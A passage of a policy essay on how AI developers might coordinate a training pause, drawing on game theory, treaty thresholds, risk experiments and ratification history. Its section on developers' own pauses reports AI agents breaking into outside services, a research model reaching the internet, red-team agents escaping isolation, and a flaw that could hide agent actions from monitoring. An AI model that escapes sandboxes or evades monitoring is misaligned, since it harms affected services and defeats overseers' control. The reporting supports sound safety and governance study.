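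The benefit can also depend on who pauses. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued without them. In the game's terms, *b* would then be negative for a careful developer that pauses alone and positive only once less careful ones stop too. That is a good argument for a threshold, but it depends on the company's own judgement that it is among the careful developers, which every developer could claim.

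### Thresholds in treaties

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties had ratified it by then and they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. If they missed the date, it would start 90 days after they met both conditions. Requiring both prevented the treaty from starting with only 11 small users, which would have had little effect, or with a few large users but without much of the world. The protocol started on time, with 29 states and the European Economic Community covering about 82 per cent of consumption.

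The threshold was only part of the reason. Parties also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join became more expensive as membership grew. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs.

The United States also had little reason to free ride. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the protocol to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion in benefits. Barrett used these estimates in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Because *b* far exceeded *c* for the United States, one of the largest users, Montreal is weak evidence that a threshold can secure cooperation when every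 party would rather leave the work to others.

Ratification rules have let a few states delay or block other treaties. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, with 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001, so it could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several have not, so it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. The framers of the US Constitution avoided giving any single state a veto by requiring only nine of the 13 states to ratify.

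Drafters of an AI pause could copy the Montreal Protocol by having the pause take effect only after four companies that together control, say, two-thirds of the computing power used for frontier training have signed. They would need reliable figures for those shares, but companies treat them as commercial secrets. Naming the required companies would be simpler, but any one of them could then block the pause by not signing. In either case, a deadline for the required signatures would help, because a developer that had already signed would know when it could stop waiting and reconsider.

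### Two experiments on avoiding a shared loss

In the game above, each additional pause helps by the same amount. But a catastrophe might happen only past some threshold, in which case restraint has little value until there is enough of it to prevent the catastrophe. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this kind of problem experimentally in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008).

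The experiment had 180 students in 30 groups of six, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone could see what the others had paid. If the group reached €120, an average of €20 each, the students kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

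Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none of ten at 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Letting the group fail at 10 per cent therefore made sense for students who cared only about money. At 90 per cent, students would keep more if their group succeeded, yet half the groups failed. Developers who agree that the danger is severe may likewise fail to coordinate, and those who put the risk at 10 per cent may refuse an agreement without being careless or confused.

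Those students knew the target exactly. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when people don't. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each, ten worth €1 each and a separate €20. Every chip given to the group paid €0.05 to each member. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Students could propose a group target and pledge an amount before they gave anything, but neither was binding.

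Most groups that knew the threshold gave enough to reach it. Making the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, changed little. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, average giving fell below 100, which made the loss almost certain. Giving fell this low even though students had proposed much higher targets.

The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine students have given 135, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips that cost €6. If the threshold is uncertain, one more €1 chip cuts the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver, plus the 5 cents that every chip returns. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the members would do best together by giving everything, but each does best individually by keeping the €1 chips.

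AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows at what capability a model would become uncontrollable. A company that trains slightly past an agreed limit will probably cause no disaster, and it can use that to justify exceeding the limit. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often cooperated once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Research that narrows the range of capabilities at which control might be lost could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if the estimated size of the catastrophe stayed the same.

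Both experiments used students, modest sums and games that lasted perhaps an hour. Companies deal with one another for years, can negotiate and can ask a government to enforce a deal, which should make cooperation easier. But they also have much more to gain from cheating, and their shareholders can object. The results are better evidence about which conditions make cooperation harder than about how often developers would cooperate.

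### What developers have done alone

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and neither pause depended on what rivals did. The first followed a July attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other unnamed services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by which time the company had new security requirements for training environments.

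OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden continues after the pause, as the company estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But OpenAI did not give up its competitive position, and it launched its Astra model within days of restarting the large run.

The second pause began after a research model got limited internet access on 20 September through a flaw in a network setting, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software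 flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet.

OpenAI made repairs during the 11 days, but outsiders know less about how good the repairs were. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

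OpenAI's own agents had broken into other people's systems, which exposed it to lawsuits, regulation and further accidents. It may therefore have gained more from these short pauses than it lost, as the United States did from cutting ozone-destroying chemicals, so the pauses do not show that it would accept a loss for the common good. A developer that has had no incident does not get this private benefit and would find the same pause harder to justify.

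Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and will wait longer if dissatisfied with progress. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. The company is also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether new training methods would make models harder to monitor. Much of this work protects the company's own secrets as well as the public.

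Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to 12 months that Amodei gives as the American lead over Chinese models. The 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research uses up much less of a lead. The wait is experimental, and according to Lotz it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. This is one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company listed, and Amodei published his proposals for a law at the same time. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of rules for everyone, or bought for unrelated reasons. Still, a rival's chief executive would now find it harder to argue that the stock market makes a six-week delay impossible.

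Nobody can yet measure how much competitive position companies lose through these pauses. Companies plan releases months ahead, so a rival's launch during an 11-day or two-week halt would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic's delay is still running. OpenAI, one of its main competitors, said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. The two delays overlapped, but neither company had promised the other anything, and either could end its delay at any time.

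Amodei has a theory of why acting alone can work, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and that a leading company can influence others more.

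The game shows how strong this effect would have to be. A developer that pauses first gets −4 if nobody follows and 8 if all four rivals do. If those are the only outcomes, pausing first is worthwhile when the chance of being followed is above one in three. If at most two rivals would follow, the developer can get only 2, and the chance that they follow must be above two in three. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which supports the theory for measures that require little sacrifice. The six-week delay had been public for only a few days in early December, which is too short a time to tell whether other developers will copy it.

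According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI, by contrast, cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. The company could pause alone, but it now wants some assurance about what its rivals will do.

### Clauses that loosen safeguards when a rival does

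Several developers already make their safety promises conditional on what rivals do, in ways that can reduce protection. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models when judging how much risk a company's own model added. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these policies have changed since that count in October 2025.

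The clauses differed widely. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government. From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did the same, but removed that line in September. Meta's test asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, so a dangerous model already on the market could make the danger from Meta's own model look less important.

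OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most explicit conditions. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. More recently, OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", with no mention of competitors. The two policies could conflict if OpenAI came to see a risk as acceptable because a rival was already taking it.

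The argument for such clauses is reasonable but limited. If the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, a company that puts strict safeguards on its model may lose customers and protect nobody. Some companies might never have published a framework without such clauses.

But a company can rarely confirm that the condition holds. Williams and colleagues argue that it would have to know what the rival's model can do and what safeguards it has, but developers struggle to measure even their own models and keep some safeguards secret. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds risk even if it is no worse than the first. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

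Small mistakes can accumulate. Suppose two companies each set their safeguards to match their estimate of the other's, and each underestimates by 10 per cent because some protections are hidden. After five adjustments, safeguards have fallen to 59 per cent of their original level, though each company believes it has matched the other.

Standards can also collapse in a chain reaction. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how one person's action can set off a crowd. If one of five developers lowers its safeguards, and a second will do so once one rival has, a third once two have, and so on, then all five end up with weaker safeguards. But if the second developer would wait for two rivals, no one follows the first, so a small change in one company's clause can decide whether the industry's standards hold.

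Companies could reduce both problems by comparing a new model with a fixed point in the past. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts such historical baselines with measures of the risk a model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline does not fall when a competitor becomes careless. A company that still wanted protection against being undercut could let an outside body decide whether a rival's safeguards were weaker, and set an expiry date for any relaxation of its own.

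### Pauses that begin with a failed test

A pact can make a pause depend on what developers discover as well as on how many of them sign. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed such a scheme when no frontier developer had publicly paused training over a dangerous capability. Under the scheme, if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all the developers pause work on similar models. According to Lawfare, they resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

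This leaves the developer that finds the problem better off. In the game, it would get −4 if it paused alone, which gives it a reason to ignore the problem, but it gets 8 if its discovery makes all five pause. Companies may also find the scheme easier to accept in advance, when none of them knows whose model will fail first.

Under this scheme, a developer in the lead may also be tempted to favor a test it is unlikely to fail, and one that has fallen behind may welcome a failure that halts everyone. A narrow definition of a "similar" model lets rivals continue with slightly different systems, while a broad one could stop work unrelated to the danger. *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the idea but argues that developers will worry about falling behind unless someone explains clearly why the costs are justified.

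OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a related design in 2026. In a September essay, he called for coordinated limits when safety work cannot keep pace. Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, thought the plan needed specifics, and Pachocki supplied some on 22 November. Developers would promise not to train past a common limit, based partly on perplexity, until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

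The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the measurements Pachocki published. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, the company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and it expects more between about 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This small sacrifice makes a later agreement easier, though the test data come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot check the results.

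The forecast of 0.68 to 0.7 is much narrower than the range of possible thresholds that kept Barrett and Dannenberg's students from cooperating. But it predicts when useful abilities will appear, and is little help in predicting when people would lose control. Pachocki noted that models can also become more capable by reasoning at greater length, without any fall in perplexity. A company could therefore comply fully with the limit and still develop a dangerous model.

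OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not specify the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord, whose signatories have agreed to develop common standards. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes Altman as saying that a discussion of perplexity "can further these goals".

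The published proposal does not state how many developers must accept the limit before it binds any of them. Five of the accord's six signatories train frontier models. If the limit took effect once four of those five had accepted it, the first to accept would not have to stay within it alone, and Meta could not block the others by refusing. The four would still have to decide in advance what to do if the fifth trained past the limit while they stayed within it.

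## Adopting a text when a large minority objects

An agreement with a participation threshold binds only the developers that accept it. A consortium, meaning a group of companies with a common decision-making body, can also bind members who voted against a rule, if they agreed to this when they joined. The consortium's decision rule determines how many objectors it takes to block a text. Objectors who lose the vote may still refuse to take part, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from states and voters who rejected a text, or nearly did, and later accepted it.

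### Who can block

If a text needs *q* votes from *n* members, the smallest group that can block it has *n* − *q* + 1 members. In a consortium of six, one member can block a text that needs all six votes, two can block one that needs five, and three can block one that needs four.

Suppose six developers, A to F, are deciding whether to adopt a 30-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. A, B, C and D support it. E objects that a company could avoid the wait by calling its new model an update. F objects that the wait will cost it sales.

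| Rule | What adoption takes | Can E or F block? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Six votes | Either can, by voting no |
| Consensus without a vote | No member formally objects | Either can, by objecting openly |
| Rough consensus | The group has answered every serious objection | E can until the group answers its point; F probably can't |
| Five-sixths supermajority | Five votes | Only together |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Four votes | Not without a third member |
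| Simple majority | Four votes | Not without a third member |

Consensus, unlike unanimity, counts silence as consent. The World Trade Organization, for example, adopts a decision by consensus if no member present formally objects. Under this rule, a company with mild doubts can stay silent and avoid the embarrassment of a public veto, but the other members then don't learn how many had doubts.

In a group of six, a two-thirds rule needs the same four votes as a simple majority. The thresholds can differ only if members abstain and the rules count only the votes cast. With one abstention, three of the five votes cast make a majority, while two-thirds still takes four. Companies that want a real supermajority in a group this small should require five votes.

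A stricter rule also makes any decision less likely. If each of the six independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a text, it passes 26 per cent of the time under unanimity, 66 per cent with five votes required and 90 per cent with four. Stricter rules protect members from decisions that hurt them but make agreement slower and harder to reach, a trade-off James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A group may therefore sensibly use different rules for different decisions. Developers might accept a majority vote on which hacking test to use and still insist on unanimity before stopping a training run.

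Blocking power also depends on what happens if the members fail to decide. Suppose decisions need five of the six votes. If a pause lapses after six months unless the members extend it, any two can end it by voting against an extension. If it continues until the members vote to end it, any two can keep the other four from training.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate online. It has no formal membership, so it would be hard to determine who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how its working groups are supposed to decide without voting. They try to satisfy everyone but don't require unanimity, because otherwise one stubborn participant could stop all work by repeating "No!"

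The chair of a group looks for objections and the reasons for them. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" because asking whether everyone likes A invites complaints about taste. The group discusses each objection and may change the text or conclude that the problem is real but not worth fixing. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. The objector should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

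In this account, how many people support or oppose a proposal matters very little. If 100 participants support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network, the group has no consensus until it deals with the congestion. If the group has already answered an objection and the objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it, the chair can ask them for new information and go ahead if they have none. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to help them decide where to start the discussion. They use humming partly so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote.

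Resnick also excludes two common ways of reaching agreement. Someone who gives up from exhaustion has not had their objection answered. If two people each drop an objection in exchange for the other doing the same, both problems remain in the text. By this standard, a package of traded concessions between developers would not show that anyone had answered their objections, even if it left every company better off.

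The method relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement. In the six-company example, a chair could judge E's objection by checking whether the text defines an update, and the group could fix the definition. F is objecting to protect its own interests, and it would lose sales whatever the evidence showed. Meta's real-world objection, that a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary, is harder to classify. Evidence could bear on it, but a chair who ruled that the group had answered it would be settling the industry's main dispute. Developers would need a chair they all trusted, with enough access to their secrets to judge technical claims.

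Losing an argument also matters less to IETF participants than it would to AI developers, because IETF standards are voluntary and a company that dislikes one can often ignore it. A developer that lost an argument over a pause would have to stop work. Even the IETF has had difficulty with the idea. Resnick complained that many of its decisions had become indistinguishable from votes. When he circulated a draft of his account, Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing it, though he called it a valuable conversation that should continue. The IETF published it as a description of principles that changed no procedures.

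Some signatories of the July 2026 employees' statement accepted its text roughly as Resnick describes. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed anyway because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools for pacing should take. Both could live with a request to develop those tools, but they might not be able to live with a particular pause.

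### What is public about the Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a standing consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord, and two of its signatories, xAI and Nvidia, are not Forum members.

In July 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up a charter, governance arrangements and an executive board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. None is a chief executive, and most work on policy, so they would probably need instructions from their companies before agreeing to any major sacrifice.

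According to the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq republishes, the Forum has one class of voting members. Each member can appoint one director, and no board decision needs the members' approval. The return lists five voting board members. By the end of that period the named directors were four company representatives and the executive director, Chris Meserole, so he probably had a vote too. If he still has one, a board with six company representatives has seven votes.

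None of these documents specifies what majority the board needs. The Forum is incorporated in Delaware, where more than half the directors must attend a meeting and a majority of those present decides, unless the organisation's charter or bylaws set another rule. Under that rule, four directors on a board of six or seven could hold a meeting, and three of them could pass a motion. The Forum may well have stricter bylaws, or work by consensus in practice. A company should find out how the board decides before it agrees to let the Forum adopt safety rules.

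A board vote also might not be enough to bind the companies. In March 2025, when the Forum arranged for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, the companies themselves signed an agreement. If a pause worked the same way, each company would still have to sign the text even if three or four directors endorsed it.

### Amendments promised afterwards: the United States, 1787–1790

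The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could change only with the approval of every state legislature. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a proposed federal tax on imports. The Constitution that delegates wrote in 1787 would take effect once nine of the 13 states ratified it, and would bind only those states that did. The delegates also sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures.

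Five states had ratified the US Constitution by 9 January 1788, but in Pennsylvania opposition continued after the vote. The state's convention approved the text by 46 votes to 23 on 12 December 1787, and the majority refused even to record the amendments that the minority proposed. Most of the minority published a dissent, and later that month opponents broke up a celebration of ratification in the town of Carlisle.

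In Massachusetts, where opponents may have had a majority at first, supporters handled them differently. John Hancock, the governor and president of the convention, proposed that it ratify the text without conditions but recommend nine amendments. The text passed by 19 votes, a much narrower margin than in Pennsylvania, but the losers accepted the result more readily. Several delegates who had voted no announced afterward that they would go home and support it. Four of the next five states also recommended amendments.

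| State | Date of ratification | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 |
| New Hampshire (the ninth) | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 |

By late June 1788, the US Constitution had the nine ratifications it needed to take effect, but a union without Virginia and New York would have been weak and split in two. In Virginia, a motion to demand amendments before ratifying failed 80 to 88. New Yorkers had elected 46 opponents and 19 supporters to their convention. After news arrived that ten other states had ratified, the delegates were deciding whether New York should join the union, rather than whether the union should exist. Some opponents wanted to ratify on condition that amendments followed. James Madison, who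 had helped draft the Constitution, advised that this would not make New York a member, because a state had to accept the text "in toto, and for ever". The convention ratified "in full confidence" that amendments would come, and asked the other states to support a second constitutional convention.

Madison had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, but he changed his public position while running for Congress in Virginia against James Monroe, who had voted against ratification. After winning, he introduced amendments in June 1789, and Congress sent 12 to the states that September. Ten of them, the Bill of Rights, took effect in December 1791.

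The amendments gave opponents less than they had asked for. Massachusetts, for instance, wanted the states to keep every power that the Constitution did not "expressly" give to Congress. The Tenth Amendment leaves out that word, which makes it easier to argue that Congress has implied powers. The amendments also left out the limits on federal taxation that several states had proposed. The promise of amendments therefore changed very little of the original agreement's structure.

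North Carolina's first convention refused to ratify the Constitution in August 1788, by more than two to one. Its second convention ratified two months after Congress approved the amendments. Rhode Island ratified only after more pressure. Its voters rejected the Constitution by about eleven to one in March 1788, though many supporters boycotted the poll. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and Providence threatened to secede from the state. The state's convention then ratified by two votes.

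Most opponents of the Constitution accepted their defeat enough to compete for power under the new government. Virginia's legislature sent two opponents of ratification to the first Senate, and James Monroe, who had also opposed it, later became president. They had good reason to expect that they could win offices and change laws.

The promise also held because Madison needed votes from people who wanted it kept. When developers sign a disputed text on the promise of later changes, whoever made the promise may not need their support afterward. The signers could get some of the same protection by setting a date on which the disputed clause lapses unless the parties revise it.

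### Exemptions for the objector: Denmark and Maastricht, 1992–1993

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and set out the path to a single currency. All 12 member states had to ratify it. The Danish parliament approved it in May 1992 by 130 votes to 25, but the constitution required a referendum unless five-sixths of all 179 members, or 150, voted in favour. On 2 June voters rejected it by 50.7 per cent to 49.3, a margin of fewer than 50,000 votes.

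The other governments would not reopen the text. In October seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament agreed on what Denmark should ask for. One of the seven, the Socialist People's Party, had campaigned against the treaty. At a summit in Edinburgh in December, EU leaders accepted four exemptions, covering the single currency, defence, cooperation on justice and policing, and EU citizenship. On 18 May 1993 Danes approved the treaty with these exemptions by 56.7 per cent to 43.3. Turnout rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

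The exemptions varied in how much they changed. The treaty already allowed Denmark to hold a referendum before joining the currency, and the citizenship exemption mostly stated that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. The defence exemption kept Denmark out of EU military operations until voters ended it in June 2022. Danes voted to keep the currency exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015. Exemptions that governments accepted to win a single referendum have therefore lasted for decades.

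Many of the losers were bitter. Rioting broke out in Copenhagen on the night of the second vote, and police shot and wounded at least 11 people. But most opposition stayed within the law. Two movements critical of the EU won four of Denmark's 16 seats in the European Parliament in 1994, and a group of citizens challenged the ratification in court but lost in the Supreme Court in 1998.

Exempting one party is riskier for an AI pause than it was for Maastricht. Other countries could adopt the euro without Denmark and lose little. A developer exempted from a cap on training could overtake the companies that kept to the cap, and they would have reason to demand the same exemption. An exemption from a required reporting format or auditor would do much less damage.

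### Clarifying guarantees: Ireland and Lisbon, 2008–2009

The Lisbon Treaty changed how the EU makes decisions and again needed every member, by then 27, to ratify it. Irish voters rejected it on 12 June 2008 by 53.4 per cent to 46.6, on a turnout of 53 per cent. Some opponents feared that it would affect Ireland's abortion law, military neutrality or low company taxes. In a Eurobarometer survey after the vote, 22 per cent of no voters said they voted no because they didn't know enough about the treaty, the most common reason given.

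In June 2009 EU leaders adopted legally binding guarantees that the treaty would not affect Irish law on these subjects. They insisted that the guarantees clarified the treaty without changing it, so no other country had to ratify again. They had already agreed to one real concession, which was to keep a commissioner for each state on the European Commission, the EU's executive. The treaty would have reduced the Commission to fewer members than there were states, and Ireland would sometimes have had no commissioner.

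On 2 October 2009 the treaty passed by 67.1 per cent to 32.9, on a turnout of 59 per cent. The guarantees took almost nothing away from the agreement, but the concession on the Commission gave up a reform meant to make the Commission more manageable. The No side conceded and did not mount a lasting challenge, as one would expect with a margin of more than two to one.

Guarantees are probably the easiest of these devices to copy in an agreement between companies. A developer might oppose embedded evaluators because it thinks they could pass trade secrets to rivals. If the text was never meant to allow this, a binding statement of what evaluators may disclose would remove the objection without weakening the inspections. A guarantee will not win over a company that understands the text correctly and dislikes it.

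### Asking twice

Neither European case shows how much the guarantees or exemptions mattered on their own. The financial crisis hit Ireland hard between its two votes, making EU membership look more valuable, and the Yes side campaigned more effectively the second time. In both countries, a second rejection would also have looked more dangerous than the first, because the government had already obtained concessions and could hardly expect more.

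If a government repeats a vote, voters may conclude that a rejection counts only until the government gets the answer it wants, especially since governments seldom repeat a referendum they have won. A second vote is easier to defend if the text has changed on the points people objected to and enough time has passed for them to judge the changes. Denmark waited eleven and a half months between votes, and Ireland nearly sixteen.

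A company can put a text to its board again in a week, which makes the practice more tempting. A chief executive who kept bringing back the same pause until two tired directors gave in would have a legal mandate. But the directors' objections would still be unanswered, and they might raise them again as soon as the pause became expensive.

### A different body ratifies: Colombia, 2016

Colombia's government and the FARC, a guerrilla army it had fought for half a century, signed a peace agreement on 26 September 2016. President Juan Manuel Santos put it to a referendum on 2 October, though the law did not require him to. Turnout was only 37 per cent, and voters rejected the agreement by 50.2 per cent to 49.8, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of some 13 million.

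Negotiators spent the next six weeks going through hundreds of proposals from opponents, whose best-known leader was the former president Álvaro Uribe. The new text required the FARC to declare its assets and use them to compensate victims, removed foreign judges from the special tribunal for war crimes, and kept the full agreement out of the constitution. But FARC leaders who confessed could still avoid ordinary prison and hold political office. Opponents objected most to these two terms, but the FARC would probably not have laid down its weapons without them.

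The two sides signed the revised text on 24 November. Santos sent it to Congress instead of holding another referendum. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to none on 29 November, and the lower house by 130 to none the next day. These totals did not reflect the opposition of Uribe's party, the main group that had won the referendum. The party refused to take part in the votes and argued that only the people could reverse their own decision.

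This was faster than another campaign, and there was a case for speed because the ceasefire was fragile and thousands of fighters were waiting to learn whether there was a deal. It worked in that the FARC handed over its weapons to a United Nations mission in 2017. But Iván Duque of Uribe's party won the presidency in 2018 after promising to change the agreement. In 2019 he objected to parts of the law governing the tribunal, and he signed it only after the Constitutional Court ended the dispute. The opponents obeyed the courts, but they kept fighting the terms and could use the government's powers to do it.

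The American framers had also changed the ratifying body, but they named the conventions in the text before anyone voted, whereas Santos made his change after losing. An AI developer's chief executive would invite the same resentment by getting a controlling shareholder to approve a pause that the board had rejected. Agreeing beforehand who will ratify the text, and who will decide on a revised one, would avoid much of this problem.

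### What research on losers shows

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a result. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues, examined surveys from many democracies. Voters whose party had lost were on average less satisfied with democracy, trusted government less and were more likely to doubt that the election had been fair. The gap between winners and losers tended to be smaller where political institutions gave losing parties some share of power. Repeated losses made losers' attitudes worse.

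These results fit the contrast between Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, and they support giving dissenters a continuing role in an agreement, such as a seat on the committee that will review the disputed clause. But most of the evidence compares different people at one moment, and people who already distrust the system may be more likely to vote for a losing party. Surveys also measure attitudes, while an agreement depends on what people do, and many dissatisfied losers still pay their taxes and vote again.

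Elections also recur every few years, so the losers can hope to win the next one. A treaty or constitution is harder to reverse. *Conditional Legitimacy* (Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, 2019) studied referendums more directly, in a survey experiment that asked Norwegians about hypothetical votes on EU membership. People were more willing to accept a result when turnout was high, when the majority was large, and when they liked the outcome. Colombia's referendum had low turnout and a narrow majority, so by those measures it gave neither side a strong claim to speak for the country.

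More general evidence on fair procedure suggests that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a proper hearing. But all four ratifications ended with an adopted agreement, so they cannot show how often these devices succeed. Governments abandoned the EU's proposed constitution of 2004 after French and Dutch voters rejected it the following year, and later put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty.

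### Companies can leave

A citizen who loses a vote normally stays subject to the result, because moving to another country is expensive and often impossible. Danes who opposed the Maastricht Treaty still had to live under it. A company, however, can refuse to join a consortium, or quit after losing a vote. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". When exit is easy, members have less reason to put up with a decision they dislike.

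In this respect a developer is more like Rhode Island than like a citizen of Rhode Island. But the state was surrounded by the union and depended on trade with it, while a developer outside a pause could keep its customers and gain some that the members had lost.

This weakens a majority vote. In the earlier game with five developers, one that left a full pause gained 4 if the others continued, so a developer outvoted by four to one would stay only if leaving also made it lose more than 4. Without such a loss, a majority vote can't make the fifth developer stop training. A consortium that wants to outvote members on a pause therefore has to get them to agree to an exit penalty when they join, before any of them knows which votes it will lose.

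## Dealing with refusals, reservations and partial signatures

An exit penalty has no effect on a company that never joined. When a developer refuses all or part of a text, the companies still willing to sign have six main options, which they can combine:

| Response | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Let the company sign in part | The disputed part can stand alone | Companies pick the parts that demand least |
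| Accept a reservation, a statement that a named clause won't bind it | The company objects to a detail | The reservation removes the duty the others signed for |
| Go ahead without it | The company is well behind the frontier | It catches up |
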